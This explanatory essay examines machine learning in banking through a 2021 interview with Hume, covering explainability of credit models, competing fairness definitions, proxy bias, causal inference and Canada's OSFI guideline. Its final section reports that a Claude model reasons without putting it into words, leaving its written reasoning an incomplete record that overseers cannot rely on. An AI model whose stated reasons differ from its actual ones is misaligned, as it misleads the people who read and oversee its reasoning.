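Kapoor and colleagues contrast their position with one they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. There is good evidence for a milder form of that view, because general models have already removed some of the work Hume described.

In 2021 Hume's lab needed a new model for nearly every task. One of its tools turned plain questions, such as which stocks in a portfolio had the highest rating, into database queries. There was almost no training data, so the lab paid people to pick the right meaning of each question from a list. A bank can now ask a general model to write the query. Hume also said that moving the lab's trading system to a new strategy took significant effort because the team had to write a new algorithm. Coding agents, which write and test software themselves, make that kind of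 work cheaper. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with such agents. The share of large organisations using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

Agents can also help with obstacles that arise after the model works. They can write the code that moves live data to a model, and an agent with access to the call centre's records might notice that something changes in the third week of each month. Someone still has to grant that access, which in a bank can take longer than writing the code.

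Better models do less to get staff to change how they work. A manager has to change the schedule or let an agent change it, and either way has to decide how much error to accept. That decision may have become harder. The payment forecaster's errors were easy to count because each payment either came on the predicted day or didn't. When an agent drafts a contract or answers a complaint, the company has to decide what counts as an error before it can set a threshold.

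## The 2021 interview on explainability and fairness in bank lending

Errors are easier to define in lending than in a contract or a reply to a complaint, because a borrower either repays or defaults. But a bank may also have to show how its model reached a decision and whether it treated people fairly. Lukas Biewald asked about both in the Weights & Biases interview, starting with whether "too much machinery" had led to the bad decisions behind past mortgage crises. Hume said she had not been a banking expert in 2007 and 2008, but she thought the big change since then was that regulators had caught up.

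### Explanation according to use

Hume's example was the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio. It divides a bank's own equity, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, by its assets weighted for risk. A safe government bond may be counted at zero and a risky business loan at its full value. The ratio measures how large a loss the bank could absorb, though Hume loosely described it as a way to manage liquidity.

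Suppose a bank has $12 billion of equity and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. If a faulty model underestimates defaults, so that the weighted assets come to only $80 billion, the ratio appears to be 15%. The bank may lend more when it should be holding back, and nobody may notice the mistake until borrowers stop paying.

Hume said that if a bank used machine learning to calculate the risk in that ratio, it would face demands for transparency. It couldn't simply "put in a black box neural network and see what happens." People would need to see clearly how each input led to the output. She didn't say that RBC had built such a model.

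Her lab used neural networks elsewhere, including in the payment forecaster and in a system that helped traders spread a large order over the day. An order for a million shares at nine in the morning would push up the price, so the system bought a little at a time. It used reinforcement learning to stay close to the day's volume-weighted average price. Hume said it adapted to the turmoil of March 2020 much better than a standard algorithm, though she wasn't sure whether it took a day or a couple of weeks to adapt.

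When Biewald asked which models she used, Hume said it "varies per use case and context". She never gave a rule for when a black box is acceptable, but her examples suggest that it depends on how soon errors show up and how much harm they do. Traders can check the same day how far they were from the average price, and a customer can ignore a wrong reminder. A bank may wait years to find out whether its estimates of default were right, so it has more reason to inspect the model. Quick results only partly replace inspection, because a trading model can do well for years and then fail in a market unlike any in its training data.

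Hume said the bank had many decision trees and some XGBoost models for credit. Her lab had built a governance tool for trees because so many of the bank's models used them. A single tree is a series of questions, such as whether the applicant missed a payment this year and, if so, whether debts exceed 40% of income. A loan officer can follow the path to the answer. XGBoost adds up many such trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) explains that such models improved predictions but left lenders with hundreds of trees and no table of coefficients to give a regulator. Biewald asked whether Hume meant single trees or boosted sets, and she said that varied. The bank's heavy use of trees is therefore weak evidence that its credit models were transparent.

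### Group and individual fairness

Hume said the bank ran many fairness tests before it put a credit model into production. She mentioned its Enterprise Model Risk Management group. Model risk management includes testing and approving models before and during use. She knew of a tool for individual fairness, but didn't know whether the bank preferred to test fairness for groups or for individuals. Her team had worked on credit but not on mortgages, which Biewald had asked about because of their history of racial inequality.

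For group fairness, Hume asked whether the model's error rate for Black applicants was proportionate to its error rate for white applicants. Individual fairness meant that if two people had similar features and one got a $5,000 loan, the other would get one too. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) traces this idea to a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues.

A model can meet either requirement and fail the other. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a $5,000 loan, with these invented results:

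| Credit score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 applicants, 4 would default | 40 applicants, 2 would default |
| Middle | 10 applicants, 2 would default | 50 applicants, 10 would default |
| Low | 10 applicants, 8 would default | 10 applicants, 8 would default |

If the bank lends only to people with high scores, everyone with the same score gets the same answer, so the rule meets individual fairness. But it fails group fairness by a wide margin. In group A the bank makes 14 errors, lending to 4 people who default and refusing 10 who would have repaid. In group B it makes 44, because it refuses 40 good borrowers with middle scores.

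Among people with middle scores, the bank could lend only to those in group B. Its errors in group B would fall to 14, and the two groups would have the same error rate. But the bank would refuse a group A applicant with a middle score a loan that it would give to an otherwise identical applicant from group B.

The two groups have equal error rates, but group A's 14 errors are mostly refusals of good borrowers, while 12 of group B's 14 are loans that go bad. A bank that wants equal treatment has to decide which kind of error to equalize. Hume acknowledged this when she said that "a decent amount of subjective interpretation" went into choosing what to calibrate as fair.

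A lending model often can't equalise every measure of fairness across groups at once. Suppose 100 people would default in one group of 1,000, and 200 in another. A model refuses 60% of the would-be defaulters in each group, which is 60 and 120 people. If they make up half of its refusals in each group, it also refuses 60 and 120 people who would have repaid. That is 6.7% of the good borrowers in the first group but 15% in the second. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes this conflict between common statistical measures, and adds that these measures protect only the average member of a group.

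### The 21 definitions

Biewald wondered what it would mean to prove that a model was completely fair. "The last I checked, there were 21 current interpretations," Hume said, referring to technical interpretations of fairness. She thought the list came from a paper written in about 2019 and promised a link, but the show notes link only to a paper on causal inference.

The number probably comes from Narayanan's *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018). Narayanan argued that the definitions carry values and politics, so a dispute over formulas may be a dispute about what people owe each other. The count was never exact. Verma and Rubin's *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018) listed twenty and found the same case fair under some and unfair under others. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) put the total at more than twenty.

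### The beauty and spa code

Hume's example of hidden bias was a business loan at the bank. The bank didn't want to discriminate by gender, but the data included a code for the type of business, such as restaurant, retail or manufacturing. One code was for beauty and spas, and women own a very high share of those firms in Ontario. The code was a proxy variable, an input that indirectly indicates a protected trait. Hume didn't give a figure for women's share of ownership or say what the bank did about the code.

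Deleting the gender field doesn't solve this. Suppose loan officers used to approve 80% of men and 60% of women, although both groups repaid equally often. Of 1,000 applications, 100 came from beauty and spa firms, 90 of them owned by women. Women also owned 300 of the other 900 firms. The bank then removes gender from the data and trains a model to copy the old decisions.

The officers approved 62% of the beauty and spa firms and 73% of the rest, so the model scores beauty and spa firms lower, even though the only real difference is who owns them. If the bank refuses any firm that scores below 70%, it turns down all 100 beauty and spa firms, and with them 23% of the women who applied and less than 2% of the men.

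Computer scientists call leaving out the protected trait "fairness through unawareness", which *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) includes among its formal definitions. Wood-Doughty and Pardo (2021) explain in a university lecture, *Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics*, that it fails because traits such as race and gender correlate with many or all of the other inputs. Hume likewise said that proxies "sneak up all of the time". If the bank also deleted the business code, the model might recover the same pattern from the firm's suppliers or opening hours. The bank would also lose real information if some kinds of business do fail more often.

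A test for individual fairness could miss the problem. Two salon owners with similar finances are both refused, so the model passes unless someone decides that the business code shouldn't count when judging which applicants are similar. Comparing error rates by gender would expose the problem, but the bank would need to know each owner's gender. It can keep that information for testing without giving it to the model.

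### What an explainable model costs

Hume had planned to discuss the trade-off between accuracy and explainability in her 2018 lecture, and in 2021 she described transparency as something a bank must select for in certain uses. Neither is evidence that transparent models predict less accurately, a claim the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had disputed in 2019. Koklev (2025) recounts in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that Rudin argued that explanations of black boxes can mislead and that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin's work reviewed cases in which interpretable models matched or beat black boxes when their builders made good use of knowledge about the field.

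Older credit research gave some support to the trade-off. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays, so a rise from 75% to 79% would mean ranking four more of every hundred such pairs correctly.

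Koklev tested monotonicity constraints, a milder way to make boosted trees easier to justify. They force the prediction to move in a sensible direction as an input changes, so a higher debt burden, for example, can never lower the predicted risk. Koklev trained models with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries. On the largest dataset, with about 829,000 training loans, the constraints lowered AUC by an average of 0.1%. AUC fell most, by 2.4%, on a dataset of Polish companies, where the constraints covered 41 of 64 inputs.

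For the Polish companies, another measure, the Brier score, worsened much more, by 12.9%. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. This matters for Hume's capital example because a capital calculation depends on the probabilities themselves, not just on who ranks as riskier. The constraints also rule out only some absurd results, and the model still has hundreds of trees, so it isn't readable as a whole.

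The explainable boosting machine goes further. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds them up:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments) + …

An analyst can plot each curve and see how much an input adds to the risk. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that this method is competitive with XGBoost, though the figures come from the documentation of the software that provides it. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues cite an independent comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. They also tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but compared them only with each other. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was reliably best, and those that aimed for the simplest structure took much longer to train. For a bank, the main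 drawback of an interpretable model may therefore be the work of finding a good one.

The alternative is to keep a black-box model and explain its predictions afterwards. A common tool, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs, so a missed payment might account for 12 points of an applicant's risk. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) argues that this doesn't automatically satisfy European guidelines for the models banks use to set capital. It proposes using SHAP to find the most useful inputs, then building a readable model from them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring* also cites research in which small changes to the data materially altered an explanation, which is a serious problem for lenders that must tell refused applicants why.

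An explanation can also be plausible without reflecting anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which popular methods produced sensible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics seemed to show that a dead salmon responded to human emotions. A bank should at least check that its explanations change when it replaces the trained model with one that has random weights.

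On this evidence, Rudin's advice suits most large lenders, because a black box would add little accuracy and the explanations they would have to add are unreliable. The case for her advice is weaker for small datasets with many inputs, like the Polish one.

### Causal inference

Biewald ended by asking which topic in machine learning people underappreciated. Hume chose causal inference, the study of what happens when someone changes one thing, rather than which things tend to occur together. She associated it with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bank was starting to look into it because it needed more interpretable models, and she thought it would be useful for modelling the economy.

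Credit limits show the difference. Suppose a bank has 1,000 safe customers and 1,000 risky ones, and gives high limits to 900 of the safe and 100 of the risky. With a high limit, 2% of safe customers and 12% of risky ones default. With a low limit, the rates are 1% and 9%. Overall, 3% of customers with high limits default, against 8.2% of those with low limits. A model that only has to predict is right to treat a high limit as a good sign. But if a manager took this as a reason to give everyone a high limit, the result would be

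P(default | do(high limit)) = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%

Pearl's "do" marks a change that someone makes, as opposed to one they merely observe. Low limits for everyone would give 5%.

The calculation works because the example shows which customers are safe. A real bank would need to have recorded why it gave each customer a particular limit. If it hasn't, more records of the same kind won't help. A causal method also doesn't guarantee a readable model, since the bank could estimate each of those default rates with a neural network. Hume's hope is better founded for policy questions, such as how a rise in interest rates would affect defaults, than for explaining why one applicant was refused.

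Hume didn't connect causal inference with fairness, but others had. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* describes causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's gender or race had been different. For a salon owner, the bank would have to know whether she would have opened a salon if she had been a man, which it couldn't learn from loan records.

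### Canada's rules on model risk

Hume's view that the need for explanation depends on how a model is used is now close to official policy in Canada. *Guideline E-23*, from the banking regulator OSFI, allows explainability requirements to vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy and its possible effect on customers. Banks must rate each model's risk and apply stricter review and monitoring to the riskier ones. People independent of the developers must review the model, and its owners must consider whether a black box needs extra controls. According to the law firm Blakes, OSFI published the final text on 11 September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027, and until then an older version applies to deposit-taking institutions. The new version does not ban any modelling approach, according to an article on Mondaq.

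OSFI also answered questions from the industry in a letter by Amar Munipalle. Some had asked how to approve a model that is always changing, which would include a trading system like the one Hume said her colleagues constantly retrained. OSFI told banks to set their own criteria for when such a model has materially changed. It also refused to relax its expectations for black-box models bought from suppliers, even when a supplier won't share documentation.

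The guideline is less helpful on fairness. Under it, banks should understand and manage bias in their data and control their use of proxy data, but it doesn't specify which of the competing definitions of fairness to use. It also defines model risk as harm to the institution, and mentions unfair outputs together with the damage they could do to the institution's reputation. A bank could follow the guideline carefully and still not give a refused applicant a useful reason.

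### Explaining large models

Banks can now buy general language models far larger than anything Hume discussed, and researchers still can't fully explain how they work. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break such models down into understandable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The reasons included a growing need to investigate why AI systems had misbehaved, and a concern that people would catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

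A language model can give reasons for refusing a loan, but they may not be the reasons for its output. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. This makes its written reasoning a less complete record of how it reached an answer. A bank that passed that reasoning on to an applicant could be giving a false explanation.

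Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons in even the largest models. One famous neuron responded to both cats and cars and had seemed to mix unrelated things, but Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Even if the hypothesis is right, a bank would still have to turn thousands of neurons into a reason that an applicant could check or dispute. A small model built on a few readable inputs can already provide such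 a reason.
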